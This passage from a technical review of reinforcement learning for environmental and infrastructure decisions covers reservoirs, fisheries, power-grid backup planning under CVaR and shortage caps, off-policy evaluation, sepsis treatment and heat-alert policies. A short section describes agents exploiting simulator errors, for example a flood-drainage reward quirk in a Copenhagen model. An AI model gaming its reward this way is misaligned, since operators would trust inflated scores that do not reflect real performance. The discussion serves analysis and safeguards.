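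They also compared the agent's recommendations with the history of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The stock fell sharply, and catches fell only in proportion to it. The agent would have set lower quotas in most of those years and eventually closed the fishery. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can know whether the stock would then have recovered. A constant escapement rule with a similar target would also have closed the fishery, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the historical catches than for reinforcement learning.

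The case for learned policies is stronger where no optimal rule is known. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues extended their work to ecological tipping points and reported effective solutions to management problems that previously had none. Two years later, Chapman and colleagues considered learned policies promising compared with fixed rules of thumb when a tipping point is unknown. One reason is that the agent can train in more detailed simulators than conventional planning allows. On the Tallapoosa River in the United States, for example, managers monitored many species, water temperatures and recreational uses below a dam, but their formal model included only three states of the river and four patterns of water release.

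However, Chapman and colleagues write that even the best algorithms struggle when the data cannot identify the right model or when outside forces change the system. An agent that trains with both of the invented fishery models can learn to keep the stock above 250 tonnes, but if the tipping point does not exist, it catches less than it could have. Robustness usually requires this kind of sacrifice, and the agent cannot avoid it without evidence about small stocks, which would be dangerous to collect.

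### Policies that exploit simulator errors

Optimisation tends to favour policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose ten release rules would each earn 70 a year on a real reservoir, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 78 on average. With 1,000 rules it will be about 86, although every rule would still earn 70 on the real reservoir. A learning agent tries a very large number of policies, so errors may account for much of a high score in the simulator.

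An agent might exploit the way the Copenhagen simulator values disrupted trips. A trip that becomes impossible counts as a loss of 80% of its normal value, while a delay counts as a loss equal to the value of the extra time. If an hour has the same value in both calculations, a flood that doubles the length of a trip causes a larger loss than one that prevents it. Draining a street just enough to make it passable could therefore lower the agent's reward. Costa and colleagues do not report that the agent took advantage of this, but the total reward alone wouldn't show whether it did.

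Every optimiser has this weakness. A reviewer of the coastal study by Warn and colleagues noted, about dynamic programming, that no model is ever correct, so a solution that is optimal in the model may not be optimal in reality. But a flexible neural network can respond to peculiarities of the simulator that a simple rule cannot use. Garner and Keller's rule is defined by ten numbers, which leaves much less room for this, and an engineer can check it by hand. However, a simple rule may also be unable to express the best policy.

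Another remedy is to vary the simulator during training. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues suggest that practice in a range of settings can help an agent cope with unfamiliar ones. If the simulators make different mistakes, a policy that relies on one simulator's mistake will do badly in the others. Varying the simulator does not remove mistakes that all the simulators share, such as a missing tipping point. Designers can look for these by testing the finished policy on data not used in training, such as the out-of-sample weather years in the power-grid study described in the next section. Such a test can expose an inflated score but cannot repair the policy.

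### When the climate shifts

An ordinary MDP has fixed transition probabilities, so it describes a changing climate poorly. If the yearly chance of a flood at the invented reservoir starts at 5% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, it passes 6% after ten years. After 50 years it reaches 10%, and holding earns only 50. An agent trained on the original river would keep holding throughout.

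The simplest response is to add whatever is changing to the state. If the agent observes the year or the sea level, and the flood chance depends on it in a known way, the probabilities are again fixed for each state. The Manhattan planners account for observed sea-level rise for this reason. Chapman and colleagues point out that managers could likewise add climate to the models used to set American duck-hunting quotas, but that this would require more computation and introduce new uncertainties. Managers would still have to specify how climate affects the ducks.

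Alternatively, the agent can keep learning and give more weight to recent data. This works slowly for rare events. Over 30 years, a river with a 5% chance of flooding each year has about a 19% chance of three or more floods, while a river with a 10% chance each year has about an 18% chance of at most one. An agent that counted floods could easily mistake one river for the other. A gradual signal that people can measure every year, such as sea level, gives earlier warning, provided that its link to floods stays the same.

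Learning on a real system also brings back the danger of exploration. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods that try to respect safety constraints while adapting to change, and groups them by how they keep the learning safe. If an agent running a dam changes its policy as it learns, the regulator's tests of the earlier version no longer apply, so the operator has to repeat them or limit how far the policy can move between inspections.

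## Replaying recorded weather: limits on power shortage compared

One way to test a policy outside its simulator is to replay recorded weather hour by hour and add up the harm and cost under that policy. Suppose gas plants back up a wind farm and can raise their output by 1.5 GW an hour. In four recorded hours, the demand that the wind left unmet was 10, 10, 13 and 16 GW. A plan that starts ramping up in the third hour generates 10, 10, 11.5 and 13 GW, so it falls short by 4.5 GWh. A plan that starts an hour earlier generates 10, 11.5, 13 and 14.5 GW. It falls short by only 1.5 GWh, but generates an extra 4.5 GWh from gas. The comparison is fair even if the operator used neither plan at the time, because the wind would have been the same under both.

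### When replay is a fair test

Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, set out two conditions. The uncertain inputs must be exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions do not affect them. The designer must also know how actions and inputs change the rest of the system:

x′ = f(x, a, ξ)

where x is the part of the state that the agent influences, such as the output of the gas plants, a is the action and ξ is the recorded input. A program can then calculate what any policy would have done and earned on the same record, as long as the policy uses only information that was available at the time. The average over many records estimates the policy's expected return if the future resembles the past. Sinclair and colleagues point out that designers can also keep some records out of training and use them to choose between policies.

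Wind and rain meet the first condition, because running a gas plant does not change this week's weather. Electricity demand meets it less well, since households may use more power than usual after an outage. Fish stocks do not meet it, because this year's catch affects next year's stock. Such cases need the methods in the next section.

The second condition is harder to check. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compares replays with two real deployments of stock-ordering policies at a large retailer. The simulator replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times, and recalculates orders and stock. Its weekly totals for incoming goods differed from the real ones by an average of 13.2% in one deployment and 11.8% in the other. These errors had little time to build up, because the simulator restarted from the real stock every week.

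Accuracy for individual products varied much more. In the first deployment, simulated sales closely matched real sales, with an R² of 0.92 (1 is a perfect match), but the R² for orders was only 0.24. Sales depend heavily on recorded demand, whereas the policy itself chooses the orders. A replay can therefore reproduce totals fairly well and still misrepresent many of the policy's decisions.

### Gas plants behind an offshore wind fleet

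*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to compare several encodings on a power grid with offshore wind. The program fits an MDP to past data and calculates the best plan with linear programmes, rather than learning by trial and error as in reinforcement learning. This helps the comparison because a bad result cannot be due to poor training.

The model builds on *Quantile Fourier regressions for decision making under uncertainty* (Khojaste, Pritchard and Zakeri, 2024). It combines hourly electricity demand from 2006 to 2020 with wind speeds from a buoy off Long Island, converted into the output of a 15 MW turbine. The 2024 paper used New England's demand and scaled the turbine's output up to a hypothetical fleet of 1,446. Using one buoy for a whole fleet probably exaggerates the swings in output, because real turbines would be spread over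 a wide area.

Net demand is electricity demand minus wind power. The researchers fitted smooth curves to its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which vary with the hour of day and time of year. The curves divide net demand into four states, from low to high, and the probabilities of moving between these states vary with the season. The fit is moderate, as the curves in the 2024 paper had a pseudo-R² of 0.48 to 0.49, where 0 means they fit no better than a constant.

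The backup consists of 13 gas plants. Each hour the operator can raise their total output by 1.5 GW, lower it by 1.5 GW or leave it unchanged, but the total never falls below 6 GW. A unit of unmet demand costs 30 times as much as a unit of gas power. Without the limits on ramping, running extra gas would therefore lower the expected cost whenever the chance of needing it is above about one in 30.

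In an earlier replay of 13 years with a different gas fleet, the 2024 paper compared a seasonal plan, which can differ for every hour of the year, with one that was the same every day. The seasonal plan reduced unmet demand by 59% and total cost by 24%, without any measure of risk.

### Limiting the worst hours or capping shortage

The neutral plan minimises the average cost, while the CVaR plans minimise the average cost of the worst 10% of hours at β = 0.9 and the worst 1% at β = 0.99. Each hour's cost is treated separately, so the state does not need a running total. The program applies Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to these hourly costs, which requires choosing a threshold, η, together with the plan.

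Choosing the plan and the threshold η together is difficult. On a version with only 24 time steps, a commercial solver ran for a day without getting its best plan to within 17% of the proven bound. But with a fixed threshold, the problem is an ordinary linear programme. Khojaste and colleagues prove that the best threshold is always one of the hourly costs possible in the model. Between two neighbouring costs, the objective for a given plan is a straight line in η, so its lowest value is at one end. The method therefore tests the possible costs from the lowest upwards. It stops when it finds a plan whose cost never exceeds the threshold, because higher thresholds can only make the objective worse.

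The alternatives keep the average cost as the objective and cap the shortage:

- Mean cap: expected shortage over the year may not exceed 43.8.
- Probability cap: shortage may occur in at most 0.5% of hours.
- Duration cap: shortage may never last for three hours in a row or, in a stricter version, for two.

The duration cap is included because long outages do more harm, as food spoils, homes lose heating and hospitals have to rely on their own generators. The cap requires a counter in the state that rises by 1 after each hour of shortage and returns to 0 when the shortage ends. Even in the model, avoiding shortages entirely was impossible with 13 plants and required a fourteenth.

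Khojaste and colleagues state that the best plan under any of these caps never needs to randomise. This is not true in general, as the reservoir with the 1% flood limit showed. But a single cap requires randomising in at most one state, so the mistake should make little difference in a model with hundreds of thousands of states.

### Results over 17 years

The researchers replayed each plan on recorded weather from 2006 to 2023, leaving out 2014 because its data were not comparable. They report shortage in gigawatts, but this section uses gigawatt-hours because the totals are sums of hourly gigawatts. Costs are in the model's own units.

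| Plan | Shortage, GWh | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7,490 | 187,090 |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | 2,928 | 207,530 |
| CVaR, β = 0.99 | 1,132 | 252,410 |
| Mean cap | 4,372 | 187,271 |
| Probability cap | 4,996 | 186,895 |
| No three hours in a row | 6,489 | 188,405 |
| No two hours in a row | 4,330 | 189,787 |

Compared with the neutral plan, the mean cap reduced shortage by 42% and raised the cost by only 0.1%. CVaR at β = 0.9 reduced shortage by 61% and raised the cost by 11%, and at β = 0.99 it reduced shortage by 85% and raised the cost by 35%. Part of the extra cost may be waste, because the CVaR objective gives no weight to savings in hours that already cost less than the threshold. Turning down unneeded gas plants in those hours therefore doesn't improve the objective, but it would if the objective also included a small weight on the average cost.

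All the plans ran on the same recorded hours, so differences in weather don't explain the differences between them. Comparisons between years are less reliable because 2007 and 2015 must be missing hours. The neutral plan cost 3,696 in 2007 and 3,508 in 2015, but running the plants at their 6 GW minimum for a full year would cost about 5,256.

The published results also omit the number and length of shortages, so they cannot show whether the plans with a duration cap avoided long outages, which was the cap's purpose.

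### The neutral plan after 2020

The 17-year totals combine years used to fit the model with years that were not. The model was fitted to data from 2006 to 2020, so replaying those years tests the plans on data that shaped them. Only 2021 to 2023 fall outside that period. Khojaste and colleagues list results for each year but do not make this distinction. Adding up their yearly figures separately for the two periods changes the comparison.

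| Plan | Shortage, 2006–2020 | Cost, 2006–2020 | Shortage, 2021–2023 | Cost, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4,251 | 148,582 | 3,239 | 38,508 |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | 2,635 | 168,939 | 293 | 38,591 |
| CVaR, β = 0.99 | 1,101 | 204,796 | 31 | 47,614 |
| Mean cap | 3,322 | 152,436 | 1,050 | 34,835 |
| Probability cap | 3,321 | 151,063 | 1,675 | 35,832 |
| No three hours in a row | 3,968 | 150,879 | 2,521 | 37,526 |
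| No two hours in a row | 3,518 | 154,738 | 812 | 35,049 |

The neutral plan, which minimizes average cost, was the cheapest in the fitted years, but in the later years it cost more on average than all four capped plans. The mean cap plan cost 10% less than the neutral plan in the later years and had about a third of the shortage. It had cost more in each of the 14 fitted years but cost less in all three later ones. The plan that capped CVaR at β = 0.9 cost 14% more than the neutral plan in the fitted years, but after 2020 it cost almost the same and had 91% less shortage.

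The neutral plan's average shortage rose from 304 GWh a year to 1,080, while that of the CVaR plan with β = 0.9 fell from 188 to 98. A change in the timing of demand would better explain this pattern than higher demand or weaker wind alone, which should have raised both shortages. The neutral plan runs little spare gas, so it falls short if demand rises an hour earlier than the model predicts. The CVaR plan is more likely to have enough plants running already.

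Such a change could be real, but the spread of solar power does not seem to be the main cause of the shortage. Rooftop solar panels reduce the demand on New England's grid around midday, and demand then climbs steeply towards the evening. According to ISO New England's *‘Duck curve’ days becoming more frequent as solar power spreads*, midday demand fell below night-time demand on 34 days between April 2018 and the end of 2021, 45 days in 2022 and 73 days in 2023. The neutral plan's shortage did not grow along with the number of such days. It jumped from 105 GWh in 2020 to 1,749 in 2021, then fell to 997 and 493 over the next two years.

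The change could also be an error in the records. The demand figures come from a form that utilities file with the US energy regulator, FERC, which switched to a new file format starting with the 2021 data. Catalyst Cooperative's *FERC Form 714*, a guide to these data, warns of reporting gaps and of time-zone and daylight-saving errors. Utilities may also change their service areas, so the same name can cover different customers in different years. Khojaste and colleagues do not discuss the break in their results. One test would be to shift the later demand data by an hour and repeat the replay. If the neutral plan's shortage returned to its earlier level, a clock error would be the likely cause.

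Under either explanation, the fitted model no longer described its input after 2020. The cautious plans performed better after this change, even though nobody had designed them for a change in timing. That is encouraging for CVaR and for caps, but the evidence comes from one break and three years, the last of which may be incomplete. A different break could have favoured another plan, so this result doesn't establish that the mean cap is the best of the seven.

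### A cap exceeded in 16 of 17 years

The mean cap also shows a problem within the fitted years. Its limit of 43.8 applies to expected shortage summed over all 8,760 hours of the year. The paper gives both this limit and the replayed shortage in gigawatts, so the two figures appear to be comparable. A limit of 43.8 GW on the average hour would have no effect, because it is about twice the stated capacity of the gas plants, yet the cap clearly changed the plan.

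On this reading, the plan exceeded its cap in all 17 years except 2015, an incomplete year with a shortage of 28 GWh. The cap is on the average, so good years can offset bad ones, but the average shortage over the fitted years was 237 GWh, more than five times the limit. Even the most cautious plan, CVaR at β = 0.99, averaged 79 GWh in those years.

A likely reason is that the model calculates shortage from a single value of net demand for each state and hour. Suppose that net demand in the highest state is equally likely to be 18, 20 or 25 GW, and the plants generate 21 GW. The model would use the average net demand, which is also 21 GW, and record no shortage. But the plants would actually fall short by 4 GW a third of the time, or 1.3 GW on average. The highest state covers a quarter of all hours, including the most extreme ones, so this simplification could hide a large part of the shortage.

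The fitted model was therefore good enough to identify the cheapest of the seven plans for 2006 to 2020, but not to predict how much shortage a plan would cause. That may be enough for an operator who only wants to compare average costs, but not for a regulator who has set a limit on shortage, because the linear programme guarantees the limit only inside the model. The operator could tighten the limit in the programme until the replayed shortage is acceptable, but would then need to check the result on years not used for this adjustment.

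### Saving water on the Waitaki

Khojaste and colleagues also applied CVaR to a hydropower reservoir based on New Zealand's Waitaki River. The system must supply 1,400 MW from water and gas, and unmet demand costs 20 times as much as gas power. Inflows are lowest in winter, so even the neutral plan saves water for those months. In *Baseline hydropower generation offer curves*, which uses nearly the same set-up, the neutral plan releases no stored water in some dry winter weeks even when the reservoir is 80% full.

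The CVaR plans burn gas at even higher water levels, which keeps more water in reserve. They also switch more abruptly between using stored water and saving it. When the reservoir is nearly full in the wet season, a small change in the water level can reverse the decision, which makes the plan hard for an operator to justify. The researchers suspect that numerical difficulties cause the abrupt switching. Another possible cause is that CVaR ignores cost differences in all but the worst weeks, so several actions may be equally good when water is plentiful.

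For this case the paper shows the plans but does not replay them, so the benefit of the extra caution is unknown. The inflow records run from 1948 to 2021, long enough to fit the model to the earlier decades and test the plans on the later ones.

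## Estimating from past decisions what a policy would have caused

Replay is not enough when an action changes the outcome in ways that the analyst cannot calculate, as when a heat warning affects how many people fall ill. The records contain only what followed the action taken, so the analyst must estimate what another action would have led to. Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy to estimate what another would have caused.

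### Reweighting past years

Suppose the records of the invented reservoir cover 50 years but list only the operators' decision and the earnings for each year. If they included river levels, replay could estimate what the other decision would have earned. The operators held with a probability of 10% each year, and did so in five of the 50 years. If an agent proposes to hold every year, only those five years provide evidence about that policy.

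Importance sampling gives each past course of events a weight, which is how much more likely the new policy would have been to take the recorded actions:

w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × …

estimated mean return = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

Here b is the old policy, π is the new one, n is the number of recorded courses of events and Gᵢ is the return along each. The transition probabilities cancel out because the river responds to a given action the same way under both policies, so the analyst doesn't need to know them.

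If each year counts as a separate course of events, a year of holding has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and a year of drawing down has a weight of zero. The estimate is then the plain average of the five years of holding. If the chance of a flood is 5% each year, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of those five years has a flood.

| Floods in the five years | Probability | Estimated mean | Estimated chance of a flood | Estimated CVaR, α = 10% |
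|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One | 20% | 0 | 20% | −400 |
| Two or more | 2% | −100 or less | 40% or more | −400 |
| True value | | 75 | 5% | −150 |

The method is unbiased because the estimated means average 75 across all possible records. But no single record gives an estimate near 75, and in the most likely one, holding looks risk-free. After five years without a flood, a 95% interval for the chance of one runs from 0 to 52%.

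The number of years in which the operators hold also varies by chance. If they had held in seven years without a flood, the formula would give 7 × 10 × 100/50 = 140, more than the reservoir can earn in any year. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which brings the estimate back to 100. This method introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow.

Effects are much harder to estimate over longer sequences of decisions. Estimating the total from ten years of holding requires a decade in which the operators held every year, which would occur once in ten billion decades. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) warn in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

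A policy closer to past practice is easier to evaluate. For the plan that holds in 20% of years, the weights are 2 for holding and 0.89 for drawing down. Analysts often summarise weights by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 45 years for this plan and 5 for "always hold". But they must still estimate the plan's flood risk from the same five years of holding, and in 77% of cases the estimate would be zero instead of 1%. A large effective sample size therefore does not guarantee a reliable estimate of a rare harm that follows only one of the actions.

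### Adding a model

The analyst can instead fit a model that predicts what follows each action and simulate the new policy in it. Model-based estimates vary less from one record to another, but their accuracy depends on the model's accuracy.

A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted record to correct it. For a single decision in one state, the formula is

(1/n) Σ [q(π) + wᵢ(Gᵢ − q(aᵢ))]

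where q(aᵢ) is the predicted return for the recorded action and q(π) is the prediction for the new policy. The result is correct on average if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are correct.

Suppose engineers put the chance of a flood at 6% and so predict 70 a year from holding. If the operators held in three years, all without a flood, importance sampling gives 60 and the doubly robust estimate is 88. With seven such years, the figures are 140 and 112. The model therefore removes much of the variation due to the number of years of holding, but it cannot make up for the lack of floods in the record. With five flood-free years, both methods give 100, which is further from the true value of 75 than the engineers' prediction of 70.

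### Overlap and hidden common causes

All of these corrections depend on overlap, meaning that the old policy had a real chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same situation. Importance sampling also requires the old policy's action probabilities, which human operators rarely record.

In the earlier snow-survey example, the chance of a flood was 1% after little snow (80% of winters) and 21% after deep snow. Suppose the operators read the survey and held in 12% of winters with little snow but only 2% of those with deep snow. They would still hold in 10% of years overall, but only 1.8% of those years would bring a flood. An analyst who doesn't know about the survey would estimate the mean return from always holding at 91, when the true figure is 75. More years of data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate.

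Snow is a hidden common cause, or confounder, because it affects both the decision and the outcome. An analyst who has the survey can get the right answer on average by using weights of 8.3 for holding after little snow and 50 for holding after deep snow. But the operators held after deep snow only about once in 250 years, so a 50-year record will probably contain no such case. If they had never held after deep snow, there would be no overlap, and the analyst could not answer the question from the record.

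Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistic can confirm that the data include every confounder, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether they do. But Chandak and colleagues prove that importance sampling needs no further adjustment, even when some causes went unrecorded, if the analyst knows the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. If the operator had noted this probability each year, as "12%" or "2%", the snow survey would have been unnecessary. An automated controller can log these probabilities easily.

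### From the mean to the worst outcomes

An estimate of the mean is not enough to check a limit on floods or CVaR. Chandak and colleagues apply the weights to the whole distribution of returns:

F(x) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × 1[Gᵢ ≤ x]

The last term is 1 if the return was x or less and 0 otherwise, so F(x) estimates the chance of a return that low under the new policy. If a return below x counts as breaking a rule, F(x) is the estimated violation rate. The analyst can also calculate the variance, VaR or CVaR from the same distribution.

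Their formula for CVaR sums all weighted returns that are no better than VaR and divides by α. Like the shortcut described earlier, it works only for continuous outcomes. It would wrongly give 750 for holding at α = 10%, even with the true probabilities. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula avoids this error.

To show how uncertain the estimates are, Chandak and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for F(x) at several values of x and join these intervals into a band. The lowest CVaR of any distribution inside the band is a lower bound on the policy's CVaR. All such bounds hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, so the analyst can check several risk measures without adjusting the confidence level for each.

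*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) developed a similar method for single decisions, and *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to sequences. Both papers show how much an error in the estimated distribution can change each risk measure. If returns span a range D, an error of ε in the distribution changes the mean by at most Dε and CVaR by at most Dε/α. The measures that matter most for safety, such as CVaR at a small α, are therefore the hardest to estimate. For example, returns from holding span 500, so an error of one percentage point can change the mean by up to 5 and CVaR at α = 5% by up to 100.

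The error in the distribution itself depends on the average squared weight divided by the number of records. For "always hold", the average squared weight is 10 for one year and 1,000 for three. Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough data, no other method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. A good model can still help in a particular case, and their doubly robust version had lower error than importance sampling in their experiments.

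More recent work uses conformal prediction, which gives a range for an individual outcome. The analyst sets aside some past cases, measures how far the predictions missed and widens the range until it would have covered the desired share of those cases. If the policy changes, the analyst has to reweight the cases. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), a thesis, does this for single decisions and gives guarantees that hold with limited data. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) treats returns over an unlimited period and can correct errors in any method's estimate of their distribution.

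These guarantees cover a chosen share of outcomes, and that share may exclude the disaster. In the reservoir example, holding gives a value of 100 in 95% of years, so a valid 90% range can contain only 100 and leave out the flood. With five equally weighted cases, no range can guarantee coverage above 5/6, or 83%, unless it includes every possible outcome.

### Warnings from intensive care

Gottesman and colleagues tested these methods in medicine, where researchers cannot freely experiment, using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a learned policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

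In a test group of 3,855 patients, only about 25 had received exactly the treatments the learned policy would have chosen. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 decisions, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the physicians' most common choice matched the treatments of only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the weights before trusting any estimate, and favouring policies close to current practice.

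One weighted estimate ranked "never treat" above the other policies. The patients whose care matched that policy had received neither treatment, mostly because they were less ill, just as the operators held in safer winters. The learned policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of them had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which had almost no recorded failures.

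Using a model did not solve the problem. The model-based estimate was about 70, even though a value of 50 would have meant that no patient died. Some of this overestimation carried over to the doubly robust estimate.

Gottesman and colleagues also found a flaw in a popular way of evaluating learned policies, which is to plot death rates against the gap between the dose patients received and the dose the policy recommended. Deaths were lowest where the two doses agreed, but this was not good evidence for the learned policy. Policies of random treatment and no treatment gave similar curves, because sicker patients receive larger doses. A dam operator could make the same mistake by trusting a program because losses were lowest in years when past decisions matched its advice.

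The learned policy also depends on how the state is described. When the researchers grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and repeated the grouping from different random starts, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. They recommend asking clinicians whether the state includes the information they use to make decisions, and examining cases where the policy differs from those decisions.

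### Learning when to issue heat alerts

The US National Weather Service issues heat alerts so that people can take precautions and cities can open cooling centres. Too many alerts may lead people to ignore them. In *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2025) trained agents to decide each day from May to September whether to issue an alert, a sequence of 152 decisions.

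Importance sampling is impractical over such a long sequence. A policy that independently had a 95% chance of matching the Weather Service's decision each day would match all of them in only about one in 2,400 summers. Considine and colleagues combined replay with a fitted model. Alerts do not change the weather, so the simulator replays real weather and keeps its own count of past alerts. The model is needed only to estimate the effect of an alert on hospital admissions.

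Considine and colleagues fitted the model to daily records from 2006 to 2016 for 761 counties, home to about three quarters of the US population. The admissions data come from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and include blood infections, urinary tract infections, disease of the peripheral blood vessels and complications of diabetes. They left out heat stroke and fluid disorders because an earlier study had associated alerts with more of these admissions, perhaps because alerts prompt people to seek care. This may be the right choice, but it removes the illnesses most clearly caused by heat and the evidence least favourable to alerts.

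For a population of N, the model's expected number of admissions on a given day is

N × λ(s) × (1 − aτ(s))

where λ(s) is the admission rate without an alert, a is 1 if there is an alert and 0 otherwise, and τ(s) is the fraction of admissions that an alert prevents. The state s includes how hot the day is by local standards, the time of year and the number of recent alerts. Suppose that a county expects 10 admissions on a hot day and that an alert prevents 2% of them. The alert then lowers the expected number to 9.8, while the actual number varies by about 3 from day to day. Because the effect is so small, the model is Bayesian and uses information from other counties when it estimates each county's coefficients.

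Each agent was strictly limited to the number of alerts the Weather Service had issued in that county and summer, and its state included how many remained. This makes the comparison fair in the number of alerts, but it gives the agent some hindsight, because a real forecaster on 1 May doesn't know how many alerts the summer will require.

Training and testing covered 30 counties, chosen because they had many past alerts and large variation in the estimated effect of an alert. The agents trained on weather from eight years, and the final test used the other three (2007, 2011 and 2015). An extended version by Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2023), released under the same title, converts the results into national totals using the median county and 49 million Medicare enrollees. The table gives the estimated number of admissions avoided per summer compared with the Weather Service's alerts.

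| Policy | Alerts allowed on any day | Alerts allowed only on hot days |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (learns values) | −502 | 142 |
| QR-DQN (learns quantiles) | −480 | 153 |
| TRPO (adjusts the policy directly) | −309 | 185 |
| A2C (adjusts the policy directly) | −301 | 222 |
| Random days | −64 | – |
| Every hot day until alerts run out | – | 143 |

Without restrictions, all four agents did worse than choosing days at random, because they failed to save enough alerts for later in the summer. All four did better than random when they could issue alerts only on days when the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, was above a threshold tuned for each county.

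Much of that gain came from the threshold. A simple rule that issued an alert on every day above the threshold avoided 143 admissions, and DQN behaved almost identically to it. A2C avoided 79 more, but the simple rule beat the Weather Service slightly more consistently across counties. On a poster about an earlier version, *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance for Public Health in the United States*, the simple rule did better than the best learned policy in 53% of counties. The choice of threshold matters, though. The Weather Service's general guideline of 100°F in northern states and 105°F in southern ones led to 1,388 more admissions than its actual alerts.

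A2C's result also depends on issuing alerts at random, with the probabilities it learned. When Considine and colleagues made it issue an alert only on days when that probability was above 50%, it issued few alerts and did far worse than the Weather Service.

### Uncertainty in the estimated benefit

The estimate of 222 fewer admissions is a reduction of only 0.03%, and its 95% interval runs from −491 to 1,131. The interval includes zero even though a test found A2C significantly better than the Weather Service (p = 0.011). That test first averaged each county's results over 1,000 possible versions of the fitted model, so its p-value does not reflect uncertainty about the model's coefficients. The interval does reflect this uncertainty, but not the possibility that the form of the model is wrong.

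The three test years are not an independent check either. The agents had not trained on the test counties' weather from those years, but Considine and colleagues fitted the admissions model to all 11 years. They also tuned the threshold on weather from the same three summers in other counties of the same climate region, and those counties may have had some of the same heat waves. The admissions model explains about 10% of the variation in admission rates.

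The model assumes that τ lies between 0 and 1, so an alert can never increase admissions, and the model would estimate some benefit even if real alerts had none. Considine and colleagues estimate that A2C's alerts would prevent 1.4% of admissions compared with no alerts, and regard this as substantial evidence for continuing to issue them. But their model assumes the direction of this effect, and the earlier studies they cite found mixed results on whether alerts work.

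In the model, the number of alerts matters far more than their timing. Compared with issuing no alerts, issuing them on random days avoids 9,697 admissions per summer, and issuing them on days chosen by A2C avoids 9,902, only 2% more.

| Conclusion | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 74% of days in the hottest tenth had no alert | Observed weather and alerts |
| A2C issues alerts earlier in summer and in shorter runs | Observed weather, with a policy learned from the fitted model |
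| Alerts lose effect when they follow one another | Observed admissions, as interpreted by the model |
| Alerts reduce admissions | An assumption of the model, which estimates only the size |
| A2C would avoid 222 admissions a summer | The fitted model, which also supplies the Weather Service's score |

The first row of the table suggests good overlap on hot days, since the record contains many with an alert and many without. Only 17% of alerts fell outside the hottest tenth of days, so the data provide less evidence about the effect of alerts in milder weather. The heat threshold therefore also keeps the agent closer to decisions that forecasters have tried.

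*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) later used the same simulator to test an agent in which a language model proposes written rules for issuing alerts and a learned policy chooses between them. This agent received higher rewards than PPO, even when PPO had 50 times as many training steps. The result supports the finding that standard methods perform poorly in this simulator, but the same admissions model determined both agents' rewards. Tec and colleagues describe their work as "purely a simulated study".

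Separate evidence suggests that alert thresholds could be improved. *Assessment of extreme heat and hospitalizations to inform early warning systems* (Vaidyanathan, Saha and colleagues, 2019) analysed hospital admissions in 1,617 US counties from 2003 to 2012. In some regions, heat-related admissions began to rise at temperatures below the Weather Service's alert range. That is a reason to review the thresholds there, but the study measured the effect of heat, not of alerts, so it cannot show how many admissions alerts at lower temperatures would prevent.

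## Testing whether predicted risks match observed frequencies

Several encodings depend on the agent's numerical predictions. An agent that maximises CVaR relies on its estimate of the worst outcomes, and a shield with a safety critic relies on a predicted chance of staying safe. The model behind the power-grid plan predicted that the plan would stay within its shortage cap, but the plan exceeded the cap in 16 of 17 years. A backtest compares such predictions with actual outcomes. Most backtests come from banking, where regulators use them to check banks' estimates of their own market risk.

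### Counting breaches

If a VaR forecast at α = 5% is right, outcomes fall below it in about 5% of periods. Each such outcome is a breach. The standard count test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. For x breaches in n periods and a predicted rate p, the statistic is

LR = 2 [x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))]

The test statistic is zero when the observed breach rate equals the predicted one and grows as they diverge. If the forecast is right and breaches are independent, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples, so the analyst rejects the forecast when the statistic is above that value. The same formula can be used to test a predicted chance of flooding, with floods counted as breaches.

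| Breaches | Periods | Statistic at a predicted 5% | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.13 | Reject |
| 2 | 20 | 0.83 | Do not reject |
| 0 | 20 | 2.05 | Do not reject |
| 0 | 38 | 3.90 | Reject as too cautious |

The first two records have the same breach rate, twice the predicted one, but only the longer record is enough to reject the forecast.

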